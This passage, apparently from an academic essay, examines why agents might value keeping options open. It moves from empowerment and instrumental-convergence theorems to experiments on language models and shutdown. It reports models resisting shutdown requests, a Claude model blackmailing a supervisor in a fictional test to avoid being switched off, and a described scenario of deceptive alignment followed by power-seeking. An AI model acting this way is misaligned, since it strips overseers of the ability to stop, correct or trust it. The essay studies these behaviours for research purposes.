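The active inference agent has a setting that controls how strictly it follows its best plan. It survived for an average of 539 steps at the loosest setting and 4,883 at the strictest. The strictest version lived longest because it spent 99.8 per cent of its time at one food source. The occupancy agent lived about as long as a fairly loose version, so it gave up a much longer life in order to behave more variably.

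Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that the maximum occupancy principle combines exploration and survival, while active inference trades one for the other. This result depends partly on the penalty they gave the active inference agent for dying. They set it at 100, although the agent's preferences imply a penalty of about 1,382. With the higher penalty, the agent lived far longer but used much less of the grid. They also describe the maximum occupancy principle as having no parameter to tune, but they had to choose values for β and γ. Moreno-Bote helped develop the principle and is an author of both comparisons, so a test designed by supporters of active inference would be useful.

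### Entropy as a force

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, tried to get similar behaviour from physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules can arrange themselves in more ways when it is slack. Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed a force that depends on future paths instead of present arrangements:

F = T × ∇S,

where S is the entropy of the paths the system could follow over a fixed period, ∇S points in the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force.

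According to Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence*, this force moved a simulated particle to the centre of its box and turned a pendulum on a sliding pivot upside down. Hewitt (2013) explains in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* that the inverted pendulum has a greater variety of possible future motions. Wissner-Gross and Freer also simulated versions of animal intelligence tests, and the results resembled tool use and cooperation.

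A real pendulum hangs down, so the simulations don't show that nature contains such a force. In their survey, Salge and colleagues point out that the force's physical basis relies on the claim that systems tend to produce entropy as fast as they can, which nobody has derived from basic physics. They think such a derivation could explain how a simple form of empowerment arises before there are any organisms. The formula can serve as a rule for controlling a machine with or without one. But Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues object that the formula, like empowerment, keeps a system close to its best states without producing much variety.

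### Noise, horizons and the best spot

An agent that maximises empowerment avoids places where its actions have random results. This is sensible if the randomness is real, but a place can also seem random because the agent hasn't learned how it works. Salge and colleagues note in their block-world paper that exploring such a place and improving its model might then be better for the agent's long-term empowerment. Most experiments avoid the problem by giving the agent a complete model from the start.

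The maximum occupancy principle can have the opposite problem. When β is positive, the agent gains from unpredictable events whether or not it controls them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of their four rooms noisy, so that the agent moved to a random neighbouring square whatever it tried to do. The agent spent more time there when β was higher. It spent less time there when γ was higher, because it gave more weight to the risk of being unable to reach food.

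The same term explains a result they call a basic form of altruism. An agent shared a grid with a randomly moving pet and could open or close a fence that confined the pet. With β at 0, it left the fence open about half the time, and with β at 1, almost always. But the agent gains only because the pet's position is unpredictable. A machine that scattered balls at random behind the fence could have had the same effect, so the agent need not care about the pet's options.

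Changing how far ahead an agent looks can reverse its preferences. Suppose a robot is in the middle of a nine-square room, with a doorway in one wall to a large hall. If it looks one step ahead, it can reach five squares from the middle but only three from the doorway, so it will never leave the room. If it looks five steps ahead, it can reach 19 squares from the middle and 35 from the doorway, so it heads for the hall. Neither horizon is correct in itself. McCarthy's ordering of situations by what a single action can achieve had the same weakness.

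The computation needed to look ahead grows quickly with the number of steps. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million sequences of ten. With the 12 actions of the block world, there are about 15 million billion sequences of 15 steps, so Salge and his co-authors sampled 1,000. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid, the food sources are eight moves apart. Their empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, so when it stood at one source, the other was too far away for it to take into account. The maximum occupancy principle takes less computation over long periods because its total is a sum over steps, which lets a program calculate the value of each state from the values of the next ones. Empowerment can't be calculated this way.

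Finally, an empowerment agent may find the best spot and stay there, as we would expect if it valued options only for themselves. The block-world agent that counted holes it would never dig resembles a person who simply likes having a full bookshelf. Ramírez-Ruiz and his co-authors treat staying put as a defect, and it would be one in a robot that was supposed to explore. In an agent that values options for themselves, it is a defect only if the measure counts options wrongly, for example by including holes from which the agent could never return. Salge and his co-authors mention a variant called "sustainable empowerment", which counts only places from which the agent could get back.

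### Whether the preference belongs to the agent

Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that his software "self-determines what its own objective is". The software can find its own way to balance a pole, but its designers chose the objective, the horizon and what counts as a different future. Salge and his co-authors likewise decided that only the agent's location would count in the block world. But a preference can belong to an agent even if someone else gave it that preference, just as an animal's taste for sugar is its own although natural selection produced it.

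A better reason for doubt is that a formula may describe behaviour without helping to produce it. A designer could work out the best action for every situation in advance and give the agent only a table of the results. The agent would then act the same way without comparing anything, like McCarthy's noughts-and-crosses program, which looks up its moves. The simulated pendulum is a clearer case, because the simulation calculates the possible paths and applies the force. The pendulum no more prefers to be upright than a stretched rubber band prefers to be slack. The block-world agent, however, estimates how many places each action would let it reach and chooses by comparing the estimates. That meets even Spurrett's strict definition of a preference, since the agent represents how much its actions are worth on a common scale.

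These experiments don't include the cost test, so they don't show whether the agent's preference is intrinsic. The block-world agents had nothing to give up, because their only aim was to reach more places. But a programmer could easily build an agent that passes the test. Suppose we program greedy John to value a situation at the money he expects from it plus two dollars for every bit of empowerment. The door with both of his original actions behind it offers 1 bit more than the door with only one, so he will pay up to two dollars for it and then take the two million dollars, as he knew he would. His preference for the larger menu isn't derived from the money. Unlike Munuera's participants, who may have valued the act of choosing, he would also pay up to about $1.17 to go from two options to three, a gain of 0.58 bits.

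An agent that maximises occupancy is harder to classify from its behaviour. With β at 0, adding a third action as good as the other two raises the value of a step from ln 2 to ln 3, a gain of 0.41, and the agent uses the new action a third of the time. Economists use the same formula for a person whose liking for each option varies at random in a particular way. She would value the menus as the agent does and choose each option just as often, but her preference for the larger menu would be derived, because she would value it only for letting her choose different things as her wants changed from day to day. We know the agent has no changing tastes because we can read its program, which we can't do with a person or a pigeon. The program assigns value to variety in the agent's actions for its own sake, so the agent's preference for a larger menu is derived from the variety it expects.

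A designer may also have a practical reason for building in empowerment. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues for artificial agents that can be damaged and die, and proposes that they maximise empowerment to stay alive. If an agent works out that more control will help it survive, its preference for options is derived, as it would be with any other goal that options serve. If the designer makes the agent value empowerment for its own sake, the agent's preference is intrinsic, even though the designer's reason is survival. The two agents would behave differently if they knew that nothing could harm them. An agent that cared only about survival would have no reason to bridge a stream, while one that valued empowerment would build the bridge if it let the agent reach more places.

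## Artificial agents that pursue other goals

Programmers usually build machines to do something specific, such as win a game or deliver a parcel, and don't make them value options. Such a machine might still keep its options open if doing so helped with almost any task. Its preference would then be derived, like the commuter's.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that we should expect advanced AI systems to want to survive, improve themselves, acquire resources and keep their present goals, whatever those goals are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a similar list in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals, the things they want for their own sake, have reason to pursue the same means. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot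 that wants only to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Some writers add keeping options open to the list of useful means.

Bostrom infers that, because these means would help with many goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents have several goals at once. More money would help him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

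The objection applies to options too. Another of Gallow's examples is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring more resources first might give it more ways to get milk, but would delay the delivery. An argument that agents with other goals will keep their options open therefore has to account for what they would give up by doing so.

### Power as an average over many goals

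Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed a formal theory of what agents with different goals tend to do. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number and represents the agent's goal. A discount rate, γ, determines how much later rewards count. The power of a state s is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

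power(s) = [(1 − γ) ÷ γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent gets if it acts optimally from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independent of the others. A dead end has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state where the agent is stuck. If the agent can go to either of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards. With n states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1), so the second state adds about 0.17 and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

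This is Kreps's way of valuing a menu, with reward functions in place of future tastes. But in Kreps's model a single agent is unsure what its future tastes will be, while these reward functions can belong to different agents, each of which knows exactly what it wants.

Turner and colleagues prefer their measure to empowerment, partly because empowerment requires someone to choose how many steps ahead to look. However, their basic formula counts options that an agent could not realistically find. For example, anyone who buys a lottery ticket could in principle pick the winning one, but we wouldn't say that every buyer has the power to win. They therefore offer a second version that considers only the best course of action the agent knows how to find.

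### The symmetry argument

Some goals favour being switched off, but Turner and colleagues argue that these are usually in the minority. For example, an agent might have a choice between a shutdown state, which it can't leave, and a corridor that leads to two rooms. It can stay in either room for ever, and it is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. The rewards for shutdown and the two rooms are 3, 2 and 1 in some order, which makes six possible goals. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms has it in the other four. Twice as many goals therefore favour the corridor as favour shutdown, and any three different numbers would give the same result.

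The general proof pairs goals. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the rooms produces a goal that makes the corridor best. Each goal that makes shutdown best has its own partner of this kind, so such goals can't be in the majority. The same reasoning works whenever the larger set of possible futures contains a copy of the smaller set, with different states in the same arrangement.

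In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to states therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

The theorems depend on conditions that many real situations don't meet. The agent must know the full state of its environment and always act optimally. The result about shutdown also requires the agent to care about its average reward over the long run. An agent that cared only about the next state would have no general tendency to enter the corridor, because the corridor and shutdown are each just one state. Finally, the agent must be unable to reach the same futures by some other action. If it could enter the smaller of two rooms and come back, going there first would delay it a little but would not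 close off the larger room.

Even under these conditions, the action that leads to more power isn't always best for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet two-thirds of goals favour the second action. This is possible because power measures how much agents could get on average, while the symmetry argument is about how many goals favour each action.

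Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the argument to agents that don't act optimally. The agents need only be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing their goals could redirect them from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. The symmetry argument therefore applies much more widely, but it still works by counting possible goals.

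### Take or Wait

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He treats her desires as randomly drawn and assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy her, that she is equally likely to value an outcome above or below average by any given amount, and that her attitude to one outcome is independent of her attitude to the others.

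If Sia then has to make a one-off choice between any two acts, she is equally likely to choose either, even if one would preserve her life and the other would end it. This is because, for any set of desires that favours the first act, reversing all her likes and dislikes gives an equally likely set that favours the second.

With three or more acts, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. If her desires follow a bell curve, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results mixes good ones with bad ones, so its expected value is usually close to average. An act with one certain result is more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. In one three-act example, Gallow puts Sia's chances of choosing each act at about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

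Sia tends to keep her options open only when she will have further choices to make. In a case that Gallow calls Take or Wait, she is offered a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are five prizes, *a* to *e*, and each is equally likely to be her favourite. On the first day she should take *a* if it is her favourite and wait otherwise, so waiting is best 80 per cent of the time. With a hundred prizes, waiting would be best 99 per cent of the time.

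Sophisticated and resolute choosers both tend to wait, but for different reasons. A resolute chooser compares complete plans. Five plans end with a prize, one for each prize, and four of them begin with waiting. A sophisticated chooser compares *a* with the prize she predicts she will take if she waits. If she expects to take the best of the other four, she chooses *a* only when she prefers it to all of them, which happens a fifth of the time.

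The reasons lead to different behaviour if Sia can't trust her later self. Suppose she knows that, unless she sticks to a plan, she will take *b* tomorrow whatever she wants today. If she is a sophisticated chooser, she should compare *a* only with *b*, so she is 50 per cent likely to wait. Having more choices later is worth less to her because she expects to choose badly. If she is a resolute chooser, she can still plan to wait for *d* and keep to the plan, so she is 80 per cent likely to wait.

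Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to favour keeping them than changing them, for a similar reason. Suppose Sia can choose between two prizes if she keeps her desires, but will take the first prize if she changes them. She may also care about whether her desires change. If the three results are equally likely to be her favourite, there is a two-thirds chance that she should keep her desires, because keeping them leads to two of the three results.

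### A tendency among many agents

The 80 per cent figure describes what a group of possible agents would do. If five agents each have a different favourite among the five prizes, the one that wants *a* takes it on the first day and gives up the other four. The agent that wants *c* waits two days, takes *c* and gives up *d* and *e*. Only the agent that wants *e* keeps the game going to the end. Each agent acts to get its favourite prize, so none of them shows an intrinsic preference for open options.

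Suppose each agent values its favourite prize at 10 and the others at nothing. Waiting is worth 10 more than taking *a* to four of the agents and 10 less to the fifth, for an average gain of 6. A single agent that will find out tomorrow which prize is its favourite can expect 0.2 × 10 = 2 if it takes *a* today and 0.8 × 10 = 8 if it waits. It will therefore give up as much as 6 in value to wait.

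The two calculations give the same figure, but they differ in who is uncertain. The single agent doesn't know what it will want, so it has a derived preference for waiting. The five agents each know what they want, but we don't know which of them we are dealing with. If we learn that an agent wants *a*, the probability that it will wait falls from 80 per cent to zero.

Thorstad makes a related objection to the symmetry argument. Rearranging an agent's values does little to help us predict its behaviour, because the agent acts on the values it has. If greedy John preferred to be poorer, he would choose one million dollars over two million, but that doesn't help us predict what he will actually do. The symmetry argument is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an unfamiliar agent, provided we have good reason to treat its possible goals as equally likely.

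An agent with a fixed goal can have a derived preference for keeping its options open if it is unsure of the facts. For example, Russell's robot has the goal of getting coffee but doesn't know which café is open. This is ordinary option value, and it doesn't depend on what goals other robots might have.

### Russian roulette

An option that leaves an agent more choices later can also make it less likely to survive. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again.

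Suppose Sia is resolute and can play at most five times. She then has six plans, from not playing at all to playing five times. If each plan is equally likely to suit her desires best, she will play at least once with probability 5/6, or about 83 per cent. She survives each round with probability 5/6, so her chance of surviving k rounds is (5/6)ᵏ, which averages about 67 per cent over the six plans. About a third of such agents would therefore die, and the branch that offers more choices is the more dangerous one.

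Giving Sia more to do after the safe option wouldn't necessarily change this. If she could choose among ten activities after the safe option, she could choose among the same ten after surviving roulette. Of the 60 plans, 50 would still begin with roulette. According to Gallow, a sophisticated Sia also tends to play, although she is more likely than a resolute Sia to take the safe option.

Preferring a chance of more choices is different from preferring a guarantee of them. In the corridor example, the symmetry argument favoured survival because the agent had to avoid shutdown to have any further choices. In Russian roulette, Sia has to risk her life to get the extra choices.

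Sia could rationally play a game that might kill her, because her desires are random and she may enjoy the game or not mind dying. An agent that wanted only to fetch coffee afterwards would take the safe option. Russell's argument for survival therefore depends on the robot having to be alive to achieve its goal, not on how many choices it will have.

### What larger sets of prospects predict

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is right about instrumental convergence. He responds partly to Gallow and partly to Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He considers all the lotteries an agent could bring about, rather than counting plans. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He asks which lotteries agents with random goals would choose if they maximised expected utility.

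His simplest result covers situations in which one set of lotteries contains another. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the larger set. Suppose the commuter can only go straight home if he walks, but can also fetch groceries if he drives. Half of all commuters with random goals would rather fetch groceries, so they drive. The other half are indifferent between walking and driving, because they can go straight home either way. If they toss a coin, half of them will drive too, bringing the total to 75 per cent.

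Charging for parking shows how little this majority depends on wanting options. If parking costs a penny, everyone who intends to go straight home will walk. Slightly fewer than half of the commuters will still drive, because a few of those who prefer to get groceries don't want them enough to pay a penny. None of these commuters would pay for an option they knew they wouldn't use.

Tarsney's strongest result requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One machine can bring about any chosen outcome with probability 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. A better machine can do so with probability 0.9, leaving 0.05 for each. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes will choose the better machine. Money, energy and computing power may similarly improve an agent's chances of achieving whichever outcome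 it chooses, though Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. The tendency is strongest here because the agent can pursue each of the same three outcomes more effectively, not because it has more outcomes to choose from.

No measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will prefer. Tarsney proves this with two kinds of agent. One is easy to please and considers every outcome perfect except one, which is worthless. The other is hard to please and considers every outcome worthless except one, which is perfect. If there are five outcomes, his two situations work as follows:

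| What the agent can do | Value to the easily pleased agent | Value to the agent that is hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving a 1/4 chance of each of the rest | 1 | 1/4 |
| Raise one outcome's chance to 3/7, leaving 1/7 for each of the rest | 6/7 | 3/7 |

The easily pleased agent prefers to rule out the outcome it dislikes, and the other agent prefers to raise the chance of the outcome it likes. The situation most agents would choose therefore depends on how common each kind is. A more complex measure than McCarthy's ordering could rank the two situations in the table, but the ranking wouldn't predict agents' choices without information about their goals.

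The gaps matter less if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would find this attractive unless they already expected a very good result or would have to give up a lot to get it. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't get everything they want and seeking power rules out possibilities such as a quiet private life.

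Many of these researchers want to know whether AI systems would take power from people, which is a separate question from whether they would keep their own options open. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza without taking power from anyone else. Gallow points out that a world without people might offer an agent fewer choices, because other agents often create decisions for it to make. But when agents want incompatible things and won't give way, one can gain power only if another loses some.

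### Dreamland

Thorstad challenges the counting. In his Dreamland case, engineers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. In one state the agent might count sheep, and in the others it might run different internal processes that affect nobody.

Suppose Dreamland has 100 states and the outside world has two rooms. If each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, a patient agent will enter Dreamland with probability 100/102, or about 98 per cent. The symmetry argument then implies that most agents will choose to be harmless for ever.

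If this prediction is right, there is an easy way to make agents harmless, so the danger they pose wouldn't last. Someone who rejects it will probably say that a sensible agent would see that counting sheep is much like any other state in Dreamland, and would value them all about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but it undermines the argument about shutdown, because if the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter to an agent, neither does the fact that shutdown is only one state.

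As with the red and blue cars, the count depends on which differences matter to the agent. A robot that wants coffee will treat all 100 states as equally useless, because none of them contains coffee. It will also avoid shutdown, because it can't get coffee once it is shut down either. Dreamland is therefore a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting states, but it doesn't weaken Russell's argument about the robot.

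Thorstad also distinguishes between pursuing something and pursuing it whatever the consequences. Even if an AI system had a derived preference for open options, we would still need to know how much it would give up, or how much harm it would do, to keep them.

### When training selects the goal

Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, not by assigning a random goal, and this rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the symmetry argument still applies to the goals that remain.

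One paper assumes that training gives the agent a goal, and calls a goal training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in training is the best way to pursue it. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin at the end of each level. Its behaviour is compatible with both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

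Training-compatible goals can assign different rewards to states that the agent never visited in training. Swapping the rewards for these states doesn't change what the agent should have done in training, so the new goal is also compatible. Krakovna and Kramar apply this to an agent in a new situation that can either shut down or continue. If a sufficiently patient agent could keep returning to n new states, at least n/(n + 1) of the relevant goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

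The proof assumes that every state's reward is zero or higher and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. If it could return to a state that training had led it to value, it might have an ordinary reason to avoid shutdown, without any need to count goals.

The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a compatible goal at random. CoinRun is some evidence against it. Many compatible goals would give arbitrary rewards to the unfamiliar states in levels where the coin had moved, so an agent with a randomly chosen goal might have gone almost anywhere. Instead, the agent kept doing what it had done before. This suggests that training favours goals that extend familiar behaviour, even if they aren't the goals developers intended.

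Counting compatible goals could therefore overestimate or underestimate how likely training is to produce an agent that avoids shutdown. If nine out of ten compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, but training produces the tenth half the time, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is 50 per cent instead of 90. A bias towards the other nine could raise it to nearly 100 per cent.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect a harmful bias in the goals that training produces. An AI system with goals that people didn't intend might behave well in training because it predicts that its supervisors would penalise anything else. It would then get high rewards, and training would reinforce the goals that led it to seek them. After training, it might seek power more openly. Thorstad, by contrast, expects serious errors of this kind to become rarer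 as systems learn from more varied situations, and notes that many known examples involve very simple systems. The two views differ on which goals training produces, but the goals aren't random on either view.

One of those simple systems also suggests how an agent could come to value a means as an end. As Thorstad describes it, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it developed goals of both opening chests and collecting keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A key gives the agent the option of opening a chest, so it gave up rewards to collect options it didn't use.

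The agent may not have passed the cost test, because it may not have known that extra keys were useless. Liking keys also isn't the same as liking options in general. But training might reward an agent for keeping many different things in reserve, such as keys, spare fuel and a second exit. The agent could then come to like each of these separately, or to like having options in general, even ones it knew it would never use.

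## What trained AI systems show

One simple agent learned in training to collect keys it didn't use, so a more capable system might learn to like having options. Most of the experiments use language models, which developers first train to predict human writing and then reward for good answers and completed tasks. Many concern shutdown, which removes all of a system's later options. But a system may resist shutdown only to finish its work, like Russell's coffee robot, so resistance alone doesn't show that it prefers to have more options.

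### Carrying on after a request to stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers told the models that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

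The researchers had not yet asked the models to allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction to do so, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 per cent once the instruction took priority over all others. If these models had any preference for staying on, it was usually too weak to outweigh a clear instruction.

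Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the instructions also explained how to comply. They also stopped when told they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. A system that valued its own future options should have resisted more then, because deletion removes more options than an interruption does. But giving a reason also made the request clearer, which could have hidden a weak preference for staying on.

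In an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, which Thorstad also describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat shows that a model can act to stay on, but it doesn't show why. The model also didn't have to give up any part of its results to make the threat.

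*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting a request to stop into recordings of programming work. The AI agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its authorised operator. In 63,000 trials, agents failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of test tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6 per cent on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4 per cent in recordings of real developers' work (SWE-chat). The highest rate for a single model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.

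A separate model sorted the reasons that agents gave for not complying. The table shows each reason's share of the non-compliant responses, in per cent:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop but selects "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
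| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| None | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

None of the named reasons concerns the agent's own future, although some of the "other" responses might. Agents that agreed to stop but selected "postpone" seem to have made a mistake. Biyani and colleagues warn that the stated reasons don't show what motivated the agents.

Agents resisted least in all three settings when told that the requesting team had cancelled their task. This is some further evidence that they resisted in order to finish the task, because an agent that valued its own future options might still have a reason to continue after the cancellation. The comparison isn't perfect, because most of the other messages told the agent to terminate and this one didn't, so an agent that wanted to keep running had less to resist.

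On SWE-bench Verified, the rate at which agents resisted also rose, from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, and more of the agents claimed to be nearly finished. If they had been protecting the rest of the session for its own sake, they should have resisted more near the start, when more of it was left. On Terminal-Bench 2, resistance peaked in the middle and was lower at the end, largely because Qwen became less suspicious of the requests.

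Some resistance is sensible caution. When Anthropic's Fable 5 had no way to check a signature, it failed to comply with 23 per cent of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with none when it could check. But it also stopped for only one of 32 unauthorised requests the researchers had planted in its data. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with 4 per cent of the genuine requests but stopped for 26 of the planted ones. Caution can't explain every case, because on SWE-chat about 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed the request was genuine.

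### Leaving a conversation

A model that ends a conversation gives up whatever it could have done in the rest of it. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models a way to leave. Three models continued real conversations between people and chatbots, and left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of them, depending on the model and the method of leaving. The transcripts contained another model's answers, which may have inflated the rates as much as fourfold. After correcting for this and for false positives, Ensign and colleagues estimate that models would leave between 0.06 and 7 per cent of real conversations.

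Models left conversations when users abused them or made harmful requests, but also during role-play and after a user had corrected a mistake. How often they left depended on how the option to leave was worded, and when the researchers asked a model directly whether it wanted to leave, the order of the possible answers affected its answer. This makes it hard to tell how far the models had settled preferences about leaving.

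The experiment shows what models choose when they can leave a conversation, but it doesn't test whether they value having that option. Even a settled preference for leaving abusive conversations would be a preference about conversations. A model might never leave and still give something up to keep the exit. Researchers could test this by offering a model two versions of a harmless task, one for full marks without an exit and one for slightly lower marks with an exit. If the model knew it would have no use for the exit and still chose the lower marks, its preference for having more options would not be merely derived.

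### Measuring empowerment in language models

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how much language model agents influence what happens later. The agents played text versions of simple puzzles. An agent shut in by immovable boxes scored low, an agent with an open route scored higher, and an agent that could push the boxes aside scored higher still. Across the puzzles and some more realistic tasks, agents with higher scores tended to perform better.

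A high score doesn't show that an agent wants influence. Song and colleagues told the agents in the box puzzles to reach a particular square, and an agent that is good at reaching squares will score well whether or not it cares about having other squares to go to.

Their measure also differs from the original definition of empowerment because it uses the agent's actual way of choosing actions instead of the one that would carry the most information. It gives greedy John 0 bits instead of 1, because he always takes the two million dollars. The measure suits their purpose of assessing ability without setting goals by hand, but it would miss an option that an agent valued and never used.

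### Task, imitation or reward

A model may resist shutdown because continuing serves its assigned task. It may instead be imitating human writing, which contains many people who try to stay alive and many fictional machines that refuse to be switched off. Or training may have rewarded persistence directly, for example by giving credit only for finished work, so that the model carries on even when continuing achieves nothing.

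The task explanation fits most of the shutdown results, since clear instructions greatly reduced resistance and many agents said they wanted to finish. Imitation is more plausible for the blackmail, because the emails contained a threat and a guilty secret, as the plot of a thriller would. A trained habit could explain about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench Verified, in which the agent issued its next command without giving a reason. Ensign and colleagues point out that developers don't deliberately train models to leave conversations, so direct reward is less likely to explain why they do.

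The cost test could show whether the task explanation is enough. Researchers could give a model a version of the disappearing-doors game and state all the facts, which Shin and Ariely could only partly do with people. Suppose each of three doors gives exactly 5 points a turn and never runs out, and the model loses 1 point a turn by keeping the third door open. A model that is only trying to earn points should let that door close. If it can work out both totals correctly and still keeps the door open, the task can't explain its choice. Keeping the door open should require the model to give up something it otherwise reliably pursues, such as correct answers, because points may not matter to it.

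Either imitation or reward could lead a model to pay to keep the door. Researchers could distinguish them by testing the same model at different stages of training. If it already favours keeping the door when it has only learned to predict text, it probably picked up the tendency from human writing. If the tendency appears only after developers start rewarding completed tasks, reward is the better explanation. If imitation is the cause, the model should also pay more when researchers present the game as a story about somebody who hates missing chances than when they present it as a table of numbers.

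A more direct test of the reward explanation would be to train two copies of a model, the first on tasks where spare tools were often useful and the second on tasks where they never were. If reward is responsible, only the first copy should give something up to get a spare tool that it identifies as useless.

### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

An agent that values its future options would seem to need to stay on, because it has no options once it is off. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a way to train agents that have goals but have no preference about when they shut down. The agents are meant to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of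 the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. In Thornley's sense, an agent prefers one trajectory to another if it would always choose that one, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random.

Suppose an agent can run for four steps and collect 1 or 2 coins, or run for eight steps and collect 1 or 3. Under POST, it always prefers 2 coins to 1 in a short run, and 3 coins to 1 in a long run. It chooses at random between a short run with 2 coins and a long run with 3, and would still do so if the long run offered 300 coins.

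No single scale of value could produce these choices, because the short run with 2 coins would have to be worth as much as both the long run with 3 and the long run with 300, although the agent prefers 300 coins to 3. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete. Thornley needs them because an agent with complete preferences will usually care when it shuts down. If it values a short run and a long run equally, adding one coin to the long run makes it prefer to keep running.

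Agents rarely choose exactly how long they will run, but their actions can change the probability of each length. Thornley argues that POST and some further conditions would make an agent neutral, meaning that it would never give up value to shift probability from one length to another. Suppose an agent has an even chance of a short run worth 10 and a long run worth 30. By interfering with its shutdown, it could raise the chance of the long run to 90 per cent, but the effort would reduce the values to 9 and 27. Interfering would raise its expected value from 20 to 25.2, but a neutral agent would still not do it, because both the short run and the long run would be worth less.

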